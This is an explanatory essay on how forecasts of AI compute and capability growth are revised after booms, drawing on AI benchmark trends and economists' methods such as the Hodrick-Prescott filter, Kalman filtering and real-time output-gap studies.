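# Revising forecasts of AI capability and compute growth after periods of rapid growth

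## What a trend forecast is and what it means to revise one

A trend forecast takes the rate at which a quantity has been growing and extends it into the future. If a town's population has risen by two per cent a year for a decade, the simplest forecast for next year is another two per cent. Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often have this form, but some of the quantities involved have grown several-fold every year. When growth is this fast, the forecast depends heavily on which growth rate the forecaster picks. That choice is hardest during or just after a boom, a period in which a series grows clearly faster than its earlier average, whatever the cause, because some of the recent growth may be temporary. The forecaster is trying to estimate the trend growth rate, which is the rate at which the series would grow without temporary surges and lulls.

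A revision is the change from an earlier estimate or forecast to a later one of the same quantity. In practice people use the word more loosely, so arguments about whether AI forecasters were too optimistic often go wrong.

### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time is how long it takes to double at that constant rate, and it converts into a yearly factor like this:

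yearly factor = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

The exponent is the number of doublings in a year. Dividing 12 by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly growth factor gives the doubling time in months. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* report that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and 12 / log₂(2.5) gives the nine-month doubling time in the same entry.

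Three doubling times come up repeatedly. In 2018, OpenAI put the doubling time of the compute used in the largest training runs at 3.4 months. In 2022, Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, found that training compute was growing fourfold a year, which means doubling every six months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimates that the length of task AI models can complete doubles every seven months.

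| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5× | about 1,540× | 2.8 years |
| 6 months | 4× | 64× | 5.0 years |
| 7 months | 3.3× | 35× | 5.8 years |

After three years, the fastest of these forecasts is 44 times the slowest. Doubling times of six and seven months are hard to tell apart in noisy data, but their forecasts differ by a factor of 1.8 by then. The disagreement looks much smaller in the last column, where the fastest and slowest forecasts reach a thousandfold increase only three years apart. The ratio between forecasts matters more to someone planning for a fixed date, and the gap in years matters more to someone asking when a threshold will be reached.

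Charts of exponential growth usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the length of programming task that various models could manage, measured by how long the work would take a human: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On an ordinary axis tall enough for 12 hours, the first three would fall in the bottom six per cent. On a logarithmic axis, the step from 30 seconds to 4 minutes (three doublings) is taller than the step from 3 hours to 12 (two). If the growth rate falls, the line bends towards the horizontal, which can happen even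 while task length is still increasing by more hours each year than the year before.

### Training compute, the ECI and the time horizon

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, which publishes estimates for hundreds of models, puts GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 3×10²³ FLOP, GPT-4 at 2×10²⁵ and Google's Gemini Ultra at 5×10²⁵. Training compute grows by a factor per year, so the table above applies to it directly. Compute is an input, so a model trained with twice as much is not necessarily twice as good at any task.

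Epoch AI illustrated what a trend forecast can do by projecting the training compute of the largest AI model forward from GPT-3. Fourfold growth a year gave 1×10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4×10²⁵ for December 2023, when Gemini Ultra came out. Fivefold growth gave 3×10²⁵ and 8×10²⁵. For both models, the estimated compute actually used falls between the two projections. However, the growth rates came from data that included the later models. With only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have had to consider anything from threefold to sevenfold growth a year, and projections at those two rates differ by about a factor of ten by March 2023.

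The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures what models can do. Any single benchmark (a standard test for AI models) stops being informative once the best models score near 100%, so Epoch AI stitches 41 of them into one scale. The method assumes that each model has one capability number and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, related by a logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

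Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using results from models that have taken several of the same tests. The scale has arbitrary units and no maximum. Epoch AI fixed the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The scale is designed to be linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Progress is therefore steady if the score rises by the same number of points each year, and accelerating if the yearly rise grows. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024. Converting that rise to a percentage would be misleading because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Fourteen points is 11% of GPT-4's score of 126 but only 8% of a score of 166, so steady progress would look like a slowdown.

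When Epoch AI launched the ECI, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon described below. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year equals 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, which is roughly sevenfold annual growth. So linear growth in the ECI and exponential growth in task length can describe the same progress.

Equal steps on a capability index may not represent equal gains in capability. Epoch AI calls the assumption that one number captures a model's capabilities "over-simplified". Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius. If he is right, a change in slope could come from the measure rather than from a change in the pace of progress. It therefore seems reasonable to want two differently built measures to agree before concluding that growth has changed speed,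 though both could share a distortion. Scores are also noisy. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the recent pace.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, publishes their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve for the chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Time horizons are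 given in minutes or hours and have grown exponentially.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes people. Models usually finish much faster, so the horizon does not mean that a model works unattended for two hours. Nor does it mean that the model can do any two-hour job, because METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. Horizons also vary a great deal by domain. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

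Time-horizon estimates have two further weaknesses that matter when fitting a trend. First, their error bars are wide, historically about a factor of two in each direction, and they widen as fewer tasks remain that models fail. Lee notes that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Second, equal multiples may not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model generation that crossed the 2-to-30-minute range would appear to jump ahead on the chart.

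### Four things that people call a revision

The examples in this part that involve imaginary developers and forecasters use invented numbers.

Sometimes a forecast changes because the data behind it are corrected. Suppose a developer's training compute appears to have grown 256-fold in four years, or fourfold a year. The developer then discloses that its latest model took half the FLOP that outsiders had assumed. Growth over the four years drops to 128-fold, or about 3.4-fold a year. A three-year forecast drawn through the two endpoints falls by a factor of 3.4, more than the factor of two in the correction, because both the starting point and the slope were too high. In a real case, on 3 March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its regularization (a penalty that stops a curve from fitting noise) that had affected its published horizons.

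An analyst can also re-estimate a past trend when none of the existing data points have changed. Suppose that at the end of 2024 she estimates the trend growth rate of a series at fivefold a year. Two years later, after seeing more data, she decides that part of the growth in 2024 was a temporary surge and lowers her estimate for the end of 2024 to fourfold. The first figure is a real-time estimate, made with only the data available at the time, and the second is a retrospective estimate for the same date.

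Real updates tend to mix these two. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and dropping 15, changed 53 of the rest, and then recalculated the horizons and the trend through them. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's explanatory notes and 3 hours in Lee's list from April 2026. Since the model was the same, most of the difference presumably comes from the new tasks.

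A forecaster can revise a prediction without changing her view of past growth. For example, she might expect a 100-hour time horizon by the end of 2028, then learn that a large data centre will open late and move the date to mid-2029. Her estimate of how fast horizons have been growing stays the same. Forecasts can also move earlier. Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that the intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own development, "will be happening in 2027 after all".

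A forecast can also change because the forecaster redefines what is being forecast. For example, someone might predict "AI that can do office work" for 2028, meaning AI that passes a set of written tests. If he later decides that the phrase should mean AI that can run a project for a month, his date might move to 2031 even though his opinion of AI progress hasn't changed. Similarly, when Epoch AI redefined a frontier model as one among the ten largest by training compute at its release, the measured compute trend for frontier models was noticeably faster than under the old definition.

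Strictly, this last kind is not a revision, because the earlier and later figures refer to different quantities. Comparing them doesn't show whether the earlier forecast was too high. A changed forecast doesn't show this by itself either. Forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so it can't be computed without an outcome, and a forecaster who lowers her number may have been right the first time.

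### Three questions, and the position in December 2026

With the terms separated, three questions about forecasting after rapid growth become answerable, at least in principle.

A forecaster who sees a few quarters of slow growth can cut the projected growth rate at once, wait for more data, or average those quarters into a long record, where they have little effect on the projection.

To find out whether estimates made during booms are too high on average, researchers have to compare real-time estimates with retrospective ones across many booms, including those that lasted. A few examples of overestimates are not enough, because some booms mark a structural break, which is a lasting change in a series' growth rate or level. In those cases, estimates based on the assumption that the change was permanent were right, or even too low.

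One method estimates the underlying rate better than another if its real-time estimates come closer to what later data support. This is different from fitting the existing data better.

Progress on the main capability measures had not slowed by December 2026, and none of this depends on a slowdown. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 on the ECI in September, 16 points above GPT-5 after about thirteen months, which matches or slightly exceeds the trend since 2024. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations, which include much longer tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, with weaker results on tasks that call for judgment. AI models also designed evaluations for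 METR staff, who found none of them useful.

METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the pace of progress at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had very roughly doubled. METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public cannot check much of this.

The main disagreement is about what the benchmarks represent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that in real research, AI models reach 80% success only on tasks that take a human about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, far less than the benchmarks imply. Naam also calculates that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations predicted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that estimated success on its two-to-four-hour tasks still rose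 from 23% in March to 46% in October. Naam's numbers are a good reason not to treat a benchmark trend as a forecast of useful work, but they don't show that the benchmark trend has slowed.

Growth has slowed in at least one input. New chip capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from a surge in 2023, according to Epoch AI. But chip capacity sold is not the same as training compute or capability, so most evidence on how well forecasts do after a slowdown has to come from re-estimated compute trends, periods of slow capability growth, and economies and older technologies whose booms ended long ago.

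## Why trend estimates are least reliable at the end of a boom

Unusually fast growth can come from three kinds of event. A temporary surge lifts a series above its trend, and the series later returns to that trend. A one-off step raises the level permanently but doesn't affect growth afterwards. A change of slope alters the trend growth rate. Only the last two are structural breaks.

On a chart that ends during a boom, a surge, a step and a change in slope can all look the same. A surge might happen when a developer releases a model six months ahead of schedule, which raises the best available score early without changing what the field reaches a year later. A step would happen if a training method added the same number of points to every later model. The slope would change if AI tools made research permanently faster.

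### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a capability index starts at 100 and has a trend of 15 points a year. Over the next two years, the trend adds 30 points and something else adds 5, so the index reaches 135 and the measured growth rate is 17.5 points a year. Growth after that depends on where the extra 5 points came from.

| Source of the extra 5 points | Level in year 2 | Growth in year 3 | Growth in year 4 | Level in year 5 |
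|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge that fades during year 3 | 135 | 10 | 15 | 175 |
| One-off step | 135 | 15 | 15 | 180 |
| Trend growth rate is now 17.5 | 135 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 187.5 |

If the surge fades, measured growth in year 3 is 10, which is 43% below the rate during the boom, even though the trend rate was 15 throughout. A forecaster who treated 10 as the trend rate would then make the opposite mistake, because extending it from 145 gives 165 for year 5 instead of 175. If the surge was a step, growth returns to 15, which also looks like a slowdown because the rate measured during the boom was above the trend.

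If the forecaster projects growth of 17.5 points a year from the end of year 2, she gets 187.5 for year 5. After a surge, that is 12.5 points too high, 5 because the starting level was inflated and 7.5 because the slope was too steep. After a step, it is 7.5 points too high, and if the slope really changed, it is exactly right. Projecting 15 points a year instead gives 180, which is only 5 points too high after a surge and correct after a step, but 7.5 points too low after a change of slope.

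One more year of data may not be enough to distinguish a step from a change of slope. In year 3 the two differ by 2.5 points, whereas the 90% interval around Claude Fable 5's ECI score is 6.5 points wide. The difference grows to 7.5 points by year 5, so the forecaster can probably tell them apart eventually. But an estimate of the year 2 trend can use those later years only if it is made in retrospect. This end-of-sample problem also exists in calm periods, but in a boom there is more unexplained growth to allocate.

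### The Hodrick-Prescott filter

Economists have the same difficulty with gross domestic product (GDP). They split it into a trend, or potential output, and an output gap, the percentage by which actual output lies above or below the trend. St-Amant and van Norden explain in *Measurement of the output gap* that output above potential often serves as a warning of inflation and a signal to tighten monetary policy. Central banks set policy for the present, so they most need the estimate for the latest quarter.

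A popular way to make the split is the Hodrick-Prescott (HP) filter, which the economists Robert Hodrick and Edward Prescott first circulated around 1980. It chooses the trend g for a series y (usually a logarithm) that minimises

Σ [y(t) − g(t)]² + λ Σ {[g(t) − g(t−1)] − [g(t−1) − g(t−2)]}²

The first sum grows as the trend moves away from the data. The second grows whenever the trend's growth rate changes from one period to the next, and λ sets the weight given to those changes. When λ is zero, the trend reproduces the data, and as λ rises, the trend approaches a straight line, which represents constant growth.

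For quarterly data, λ is usually set to 1,600. This value comes from Hodrick and Prescott's judgment, quoted in *An Exploration of Trend-Cycle Decomposition Methodologies in Simulated Data* (Hodrick, 2020), that a 5% departure from trend is moderately large, and so is a change of one-eighth of 1% in quarterly trend growth. Dividing 5 by 1/8 gives 40, and 40 squared is 1,600.

The resulting trend at any date is a weighted average of the whole series. In the middle of a long series, the weights are symmetric and decline over roughly five years of quarterly values on either side, as Hodrick describes. The trend for 1990 therefore draws mainly on data from about 1985 to 1995, and if growth surged in 1990, the weaker growth afterwards pulls the estimate back down.

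At the last observation there is no later data, so the trend estimate can weight only present and past values, and the most recent ones get much more influence. This happens because the final trend value appears in only one of the objective function's penalty terms, so the trend can bend towards the latest data with little added penalty. A trend value in the middle of the series appears in three, so moving it towards a stray observation raises the penalty much more.

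The size of the effect can be calculated from formulas in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (Hamilton, 2016; journal version 2018). With the smoothing parameter λ set to 1,600, an observation in the middle of a long series has a weight of 5.6% in the trend estimate for its own date, while the last observation has a weight of 20%. A one-quarter surge therefore moves that quarter's trend estimate about 3.6 times as much at the end of the series as in the middle. As new quarters are added, the old endpoint gradually moves toward the middle, the weights used to estimate its trend become symmetric, and the estimate changes.

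### Hamilton's objection and the replies

Hamilton, an econometrician, illustrates the problem with US stock prices. Applying the HP filter to the whole series gives a trend that was essentially flat throughout the 2000s, with the booms before the recessions and the crashes after them as temporary departures. That trend depends on later prices, which nobody had at the time. When Hamilton recalculated the trend for each date using only the data up to that date, it rose in expansions and fell in recessions. An observer in early 2009 could not have known that prices were about to recover strongly, and would have judged much of the fall to be permanent.

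He also objects that the filter can create cycles. Each change in a random walk is independent of earlier changes, so there is no pattern to find. But the departures from an HP trend fitted to a random walk are highly predictable from their own past, purely because of how the filter averages neighbouring values. Anyone who used the filter to look for surges and lulls in AI progress could mistake patterns it had created for real ones.

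The usual λ of 1,600 is also questionable. The HP trend is the best estimate if departures from trend are pure noise, changes in the trend's growth rate are also random, and λ equals the variance of the noise divided by the variance of those changes. Hamilton estimated both variances for a number of common economic series and found that the noise variance was similar to the variance of the growth-rate changes, and often smaller, which implies a λ of about 1 or less. With λ at 1, the trend would hardly differ from the data.

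Hamilton's alternative is a regression. For quarterly data it predicts each value from four values that end two years earlier:

y(t+8) = β₀ + β₁y(t) + β₂y(t−1) + β₃y(t−2) + β₄y(t−3) + v(t+8)

The prediction serves as the trend, and the residual v is the temporary part. The residual measures how far the series is from the value its behaviour two years earlier predicted. Hamilton chose two years because recessions and recoveries are the main reason forecasts go wrong at that horizon. For a random walk, the method reduces to taking the two-year change.

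In the invented example, suppose the regression predicts 30 points of growth every two years. In year 2 the residual is 5 (135 minus 130), whatever the cause. In year 4 the prediction is 165 (135 plus 30), and the residual is −5 if the surge faded, 0 if it was a step and 5 if the slope changed. The method therefore separates the three cases, but only two years after the surge appears in the data.

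Alban Moura, an economist at Luxembourg's central bank, replied to Hamilton in a comment with the same title, *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter* (Moura, 2022). He argues that Hamilton's regression has the faults Hamilton found in the HP filter, creates dynamics of its own, and depends on an arbitrary setting. He also argues that the Hamilton trend lags the data by construction, because today's value uses no data from the last two years. The published version (Moura, 2024) adds that the two filters produce cycles with very similar dynamic properties in Hamilton's own empirical example.

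Hodrick tested the methods on simulated data, where the right answer is known. He built six artificial series that resembled the logarithm of US GDP from 1947 to 2019. Hamilton's regression did much better on a random walk and another simple series. The HP filter came closer in the more complex cases, which included slowly changing trends with genuine cycles around them. Hodrick helped invent the HP filter, so his finding in Hamilton's favour on the simple series is probably the more persuasive of the two. He concludes that the choice of method depends on what one already believes about the series. This is awkward for a forecaster in a boom, who is trying to find out whether the trend is slowly changing.

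### A trend whose slope drifts

Statisticians can build the three kinds of event into the model directly. The local linear trend model does this with three equations:

observation = level + noise

level = previous level + previous slope + level shock

slope = previous slope + slope shock

A burst of noise causes a surge, a level shock causes a step, and a slope shock causes a lasting change in growth. In this basic version the noise lasts one period, but versions for GDP usually allow it to last several quarters. This is more realistic but makes a surge look even more like a break.

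The Kalman filter is a procedure for updating the level and slope each time an observation arrives. It first adds the old slope to the old level to get a forecast. The surprise is the observation minus this forecast. The update for the slope is then

new slope = old slope + gain × surprise

and the level gets a similar correction with a gain of its own. The filter has no way to tell from a single surprise which event caused it. It divides every surprise in the same proportions, according to how large each kind of shock has been assumed to be. After enough observations the gains settle at constant values.

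The crucial assumption is the ratio of the slope variance to the noise variance. If slopes change a lot and the data contain little noise, a surprise is good evidence about the slope, so the gain should be high. In the simplest case, with no level shocks, the gains settle where

slope gain = √[variance ratio × (1 − level gain)]

The HP filter is this case with a variance ratio of 1/λ. At λ = 1,600, the level gain is 0.20, so the last observation gets the 20% weight described above.

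The next table uses an invented quarterly series. The estimated trend is 15 points a year, or 3.75 a quarter, and the latest score is 2 points above the forecast.

| Slope variance ÷ noise variance | Slope gain | New estimate of the trend | Half-life of the weights on older data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,600 | 0.022 | 15.2 points a year | about 6 quarters |
| 1/100 | 0.080 | 15.6 points a year | about 3 quarters |
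| 1 | 0.48 | 18.8 points a year | under 1 quarter |

The same 2-point surprise barely moves the trend in the first row and raises it by a quarter in the last. Over three years, the difference in slope alone puts the two forecasts 11 points apart. With a high gain, the trend estimate responds quickly to a real change of slope, but also to every temporary surge. Lowering the gain keeps surges out of the estimate, but a real change can then take years to show up. To choose the gain well, the forecaster needs to know how much the slope of this series tends to change.

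When later data arrive, a companion procedure called the Kalman smoother re-estimates the level and slope at every earlier date. These retrospective estimates can differ a lot from the filter's real-time estimates, even if the model is exactly right.

### Why short series estimate the gain badly

In principle, the variance ratio can be estimated from the data. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed series most probable. Stock and Watson (1998), in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, show that when the slope drifts slowly, this method often wrongly estimates the drift as exactly zero. Estima's *Stock Watson JASA 1998*, part of the documentation for a statistics program, notes that the likelihood can even peak at a negative variance. Since a variance can't be negative, the reported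 estimate is then zero.

How often this happens depends on the size of the drift relative to the noise and on the number of observations. Stock and Watson measure drift as the number of observations times the ratio of the standard deviation of the slope shocks to that of the noise. A value of 5 in a series of 195 quarters means a typical slope shock is about 2.6% as large as the typical noise. At that value, one version of maximum likelihood returns zero drift 65% of the time and another does so 35% of the time. Zero drift means a constant slope, so the gain shrinks towards zero as the record lengthens, and the model averages any boom into the whole history.

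Their remedy starts from a test statistic that measures how much average growth seems to shift during the sample. They used simulations to find the statistic's median for each true amount of drift, and their estimate is the amount of drift whose median matches the observed statistic. This estimate is "median-unbiased", meaning that it is too high about as often as it is too low, at least in large samples. It can still be zero, but at a true drift of 5 this happens only 24% of the time. The method loses its advantage when drift is large, and at a true drift of 20 it needs about 2.5 times as many observations to be as accurate as the better version of maximum likelihood.

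Stock and Watson applied this to US GDP per person from 1947 to 1995. The drift in the table is the standard deviation of the quarterly change in trend growth, in percentage points.

| Method | Drift | Trend growth, 1950s | Trend growth, 1990–95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, fixed starting slope | 0 | 1.80% | 1.80% |
| Maximum likelihood, random starting slope | 0.04 | 1.91% | 1.68% |
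| Highest median-unbiased estimate | 0.13 | 2.25% | 1.36% |
| Top of the widest 90% interval | 0.62 | 2.27% | 1.04% |

Actual growth averaged 2.75% a year in the 1950s and 0.62% in 1990–95. Almost fifty years of quarterly data were compatible both with an unchanged trend and with a trend growth rate that had more than halved. None of the six tests for drift rejected constant growth, even at the lenient 10% level, but Stock and Watson point out that the tests may lack the power to detect a small drift. Even a small drift matters over a long period, since a drift value of 0.1 would typically move trend growth by 1.4 percentage points over the 48 years.

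Hodrick fitted a model with a drifting slope to US GDP from 1947 to 2019 and estimated the drift at 0.021, only 1.3 standard errors from zero. He then used the fitted model to simulate 5,000 series in which the growth rate drifted, and a standard test rejected drift in every one. A forecaster who ran the same test on real data and concluded that growth was stable could easily be wrong.

AI capability series cover only a few years, so the problem is probably at least as bad for them, unless their slopes change much more sharply relative to the noise than the slope of US GDP has.

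### How large the revisions were in practice

The best-known measurement of the end-of-sample problem comes from *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2001; journal version 2002). Orphanides and van Norden used US output data as they stood in each quarter from 1965 to 1997. For every quarter, they applied a detrending method to the data available at that time and kept the estimate for the latest date. They then compared these real-time estimates with retrospective ones based on the data available in early 2000.

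They did this with eight methods. Three fit a fixed curve to the logarithm of output: a straight line, a quadratic, and a line with one break at the end of 1973. The fourth is the HP filter. The Watson model has a constant average growth rate and a persistent cycle. The Harvey-Clark model combines a persistent cycle with a local linear trend, whose growth rate can drift. The Kuttner and Gerlach-Smets models add inflation data to the Watson and Harvey-Clark models respectively, because rising inflation may indicate an overheated economy.

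| Method | Typical revision to the gap, percentage points | Typical revision ÷ typical gap | Real-time gap had the wrong sign | Average revision near peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.12 | 1.32 | 49% | +5.40 |
| Quadratic | 2.91 | 1.07 | 35% | +2.86 |
| Line with 1973 break | 1.78 | 0.69 | 22% | +0.67 |
| HP filter | 1.83 | 1.11 | 41% | +2.38 |
| Watson | 2.78 | 1.17 | 42% | +2.83 |
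| Kuttner | 3.97 | 1.09 | 49% | +4.37 |
| Harvey-Clark | 1.82 | 0.84 | 34% | +1.82 |
| Gerlach-Smets | 2.17 | 1.11 | 41% | +1.82 |

(The typical revision is a root mean square, and the typical gap is the standard deviation of the retrospective estimates.)

For six of the eight methods, the typical revision was larger than the typical gap between output and its trend. The straight line and the Kuttner model were about as accurate as a coin toss at showing whether output was above or below trend. The correlation between one quarter's revision and the next was at least 0.80 for every method, so a policymaker who had the gap wrong in one quarter would usually have it wrong in the same direction for some time. Expert judgment doesn't seem to have solved the problem either, since revisions to the Federal Reserve staff's estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s were 1.16 times the typical gap.

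Statistical agencies correct GDP figures for years after first publishing them. To measure how much these corrections contributed to the revisions, Orphanides and van Norden also ran each method on the early-2000 data, cut off at each quarter in turn. This removes the effect of corrections but keeps the end-of-sample problem. The HP filter's typical revision fell only from 1.83 to 1.60 percentage points. For the filter and the three fixed curves, 85 to 90% of the typical revision would have remained with perfect data. For the Gerlach-Smets model, by contrast, switching from the original to the corrected data changed the estimates by almost as much as the total revision, partly because the model's parameters were very unstable in short samples.

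The line with a break looks best in the table, but it had an advantage because Orphanides and van Norden specified that there was one break and when it happened. They included the break only in estimates made from 1977 onward, because they judged that an economist could not reasonably have included it sooner. By that standard, it took about three years before economists could account for a lasting change in the growth of one of the world's most closely watched series. Orphanides and van Norden report qualitatively similar results for versions in which the date of the break was unknown.

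The Watson model assumes constant trend growth, as a forecaster would if their estimate of slope drift wrongly came out as zero. US growth actually declined over these decades, so the model repeatedly overestimated the trend. Its error bars were also too narrow, with a typical revision of 2.79 points against an expected 1.88. The Harvey-Clark model lets the slope drift, and its revisions were about as large as it implied (1.82 points against 1.75). But its error bars were so wide that they included an output gap of zero in virtually every quarter from 1966 to 1997. Adding inflation didn't make either model more reliable, because the extra parameters introduced new errors.

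Revisions give only a lower limit on the true error, since the retrospective estimates are uncertain too. Using the one-sided HP filter throughout, without updating old values, eliminates revisions from new data by construction but leaves the errors in place. Ganev (2020), in *Real-Time vs. Full-Sample Performance of One-Sided and Two-Sided HP Filters*, tried this on GDP data for 27 EU member states and found that it spread the endpoint bias over the entire series. This is expected, because every value in a one-sided series was once an endpoint. Wolf, Mokinski and Schüler (2020; published in a journal in April 2026), in *On adjusting the one-sided Hodrick-Prescott filter*, found that the one-sided version leaves too much slow movement in the estimated cycle and shrinks fluctuations of every length. They propose lowering λ and rescaling the cycle, which brings the filter's properties close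 to those of the usual two-sided version but doesn't make up for the missing future data.

The last column of the table, which covers the three quarters around each business-cycle peak, is the most relevant to booms. The average revision to the gap there was positive for all eight methods. Output had been further above trend than it seemed at the time, so the real-time estimates of the trend were too high. For the straight line and the Watson and Kuttner models, this is little evidence about booms in particular, because their trends were too high for most of the period. The HP filter provides better evidence, because its average revision was 2.38 points near peaks but only 0.30 over all quarters, as one would expect if its end-of-sample weights caused part of each boom to be included in the trend.

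There were only five such peaks, however, and all were chosen with hindsight. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates US recessions, can identify a peak only once output has turned down. The column therefore contains booms that ended in recession and leaves out periods of fast growth that lasted.

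## Are growth estimates made in a boom systematically too high?

Orphanides and van Norden's five peaks can't show whether estimates made in booms are generally too high. A fairer test would be to gather every forecast of a given kind and check the errors for a pattern.

Forecasts are biased if their average error, given what forecasters knew at the time, differs from zero. The error is the outcome minus the forecast, so systematic optimism about growth makes the average error negative. Errors could average zero over all years but −2 percentage points in the years after a boom. That would also be bias, because forecasters could see the boom when they made their forecasts. A single large miss is weak evidence of bias, because an event such as a pandemic can push growth far below every forecast even if forecasters reasoned well.

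### Tests for bias

The economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed the standard test in 1969. It regresses outcomes on forecasts:

outcome = a + b × forecast + residual

If actual growth averages a + b × the forecast, then unbiased forecasts have a = 0 and b = 1. In an invented example where a is 1 and b is 0.5, growth averages 4% after a forecast of 6%, and 1.5% after a forecast of 1%. The high forecasts are too high on average and the low ones too low, even if the errors cancel out overall.

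Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, instead test how forecasters respond to news. They regress errors on revisions:

outcome − latest forecast = a + b × (latest forecast − earlier forecast) + residual

Suppose a forecaster raises her growth forecast from 3% to 4%. If growth then tends to come in at 4.5%, she under-reacted and b is positive. If it tends to come in at 3.5%, she over-reacted and b is negative. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a b of about 1.2 for the average inflation forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists in the US. When that forecast rose by one point, inflation tended to come in about 1.2 points above the new forecast.

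Bordalo, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the same regression on individual forecasters and mostly found negative values. Both results can be true if each forecaster reacts too strongly to her own news but doesn't react to news that only others have, so that the average moves too little. A survey average and one expert's forecast may therefore need opposite corrections. However, the negative values could partly come from data-entry mistakes. An entry that is mistakenly one point too high raises the revision and lowers the forecast error by one point each, which looks like overreaction.

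Neither regression works directly for trend growth, because nobody ever observes it. *The Cyclical Sensitivity in Estimates of Potential Output* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate, 2018) instead regresses each revision of estimated potential growth on the revision before it. If forecasters use information well, their last revision shouldn't predict their next one. A positive coefficient means that revisions tend to continue in the same direction, so the earlier one was too small, while a negative coefficient means that forecasters partly reverse their revisions.

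| Source of the estimates | Coefficient on the previous revision | Standard error | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve staff | 0.29 | 0.09 | 96 |
| Congressional Budget Office | 0.20 | 0.13 | 42 |
| OECD | −0.07 | 0.04 | 1,282 |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | −0.15 | 0.04 | 548 |
| Consensus Economics (private forecasters, 6–10 years ahead) | −0.36 | 0.05 | 566 |

The Federal Reserve's staff revised their forecasts too slowly, while private forecasters reversed about a third of each revision in the next round. A single universal bias therefore seems unlikely. A rule such as "discount any upward revision made in a boom" would have helped users of the private forecasts and hurt users of the Federal Reserve's.

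### Past growth is a weak guide to future growth

The best-known argument that growth forecasts made in a boom are too optimistic is Pritchett and Summers's *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014). Official projections at the time had China and India growing at 6 or 7% a year per person for decades, and Pritchett and Summers examined how often countries sustain such rates.

They regress each country's growth in one decade on its growth in the decade before. This is the Mincer-Zarnowitz test of pure extrapolation, which forecasts that every country will repeat its last decade's growth. If extrapolation worked, the coefficient would be 1, but across five pairs of adjacent decades since 1950 it ranges from 0.21 to 0.38. Past growth explains between 6 and 13% of the differences in growth between countries, and growth in the 1970s has essentially no correlation with growth in the 2000s.

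Ho and Mauro (2016), in *Growth—Now and Forever?*, get much the same from 142 countries between 1950 and 2010:

growth in the next decade = 1.26 + 0.31 × growth in the last decade

The line therefore predicts 3.1% annual growth for a country that previously grew by 6% a year. Past and predicted growth are equal at 1.26 / (1 − 0.31), or about 1.8% a year. Countries above that rate mostly slow down and those below it mostly speed up, which is regression to the mean, so extrapolating past growth usually gives a forecast that is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

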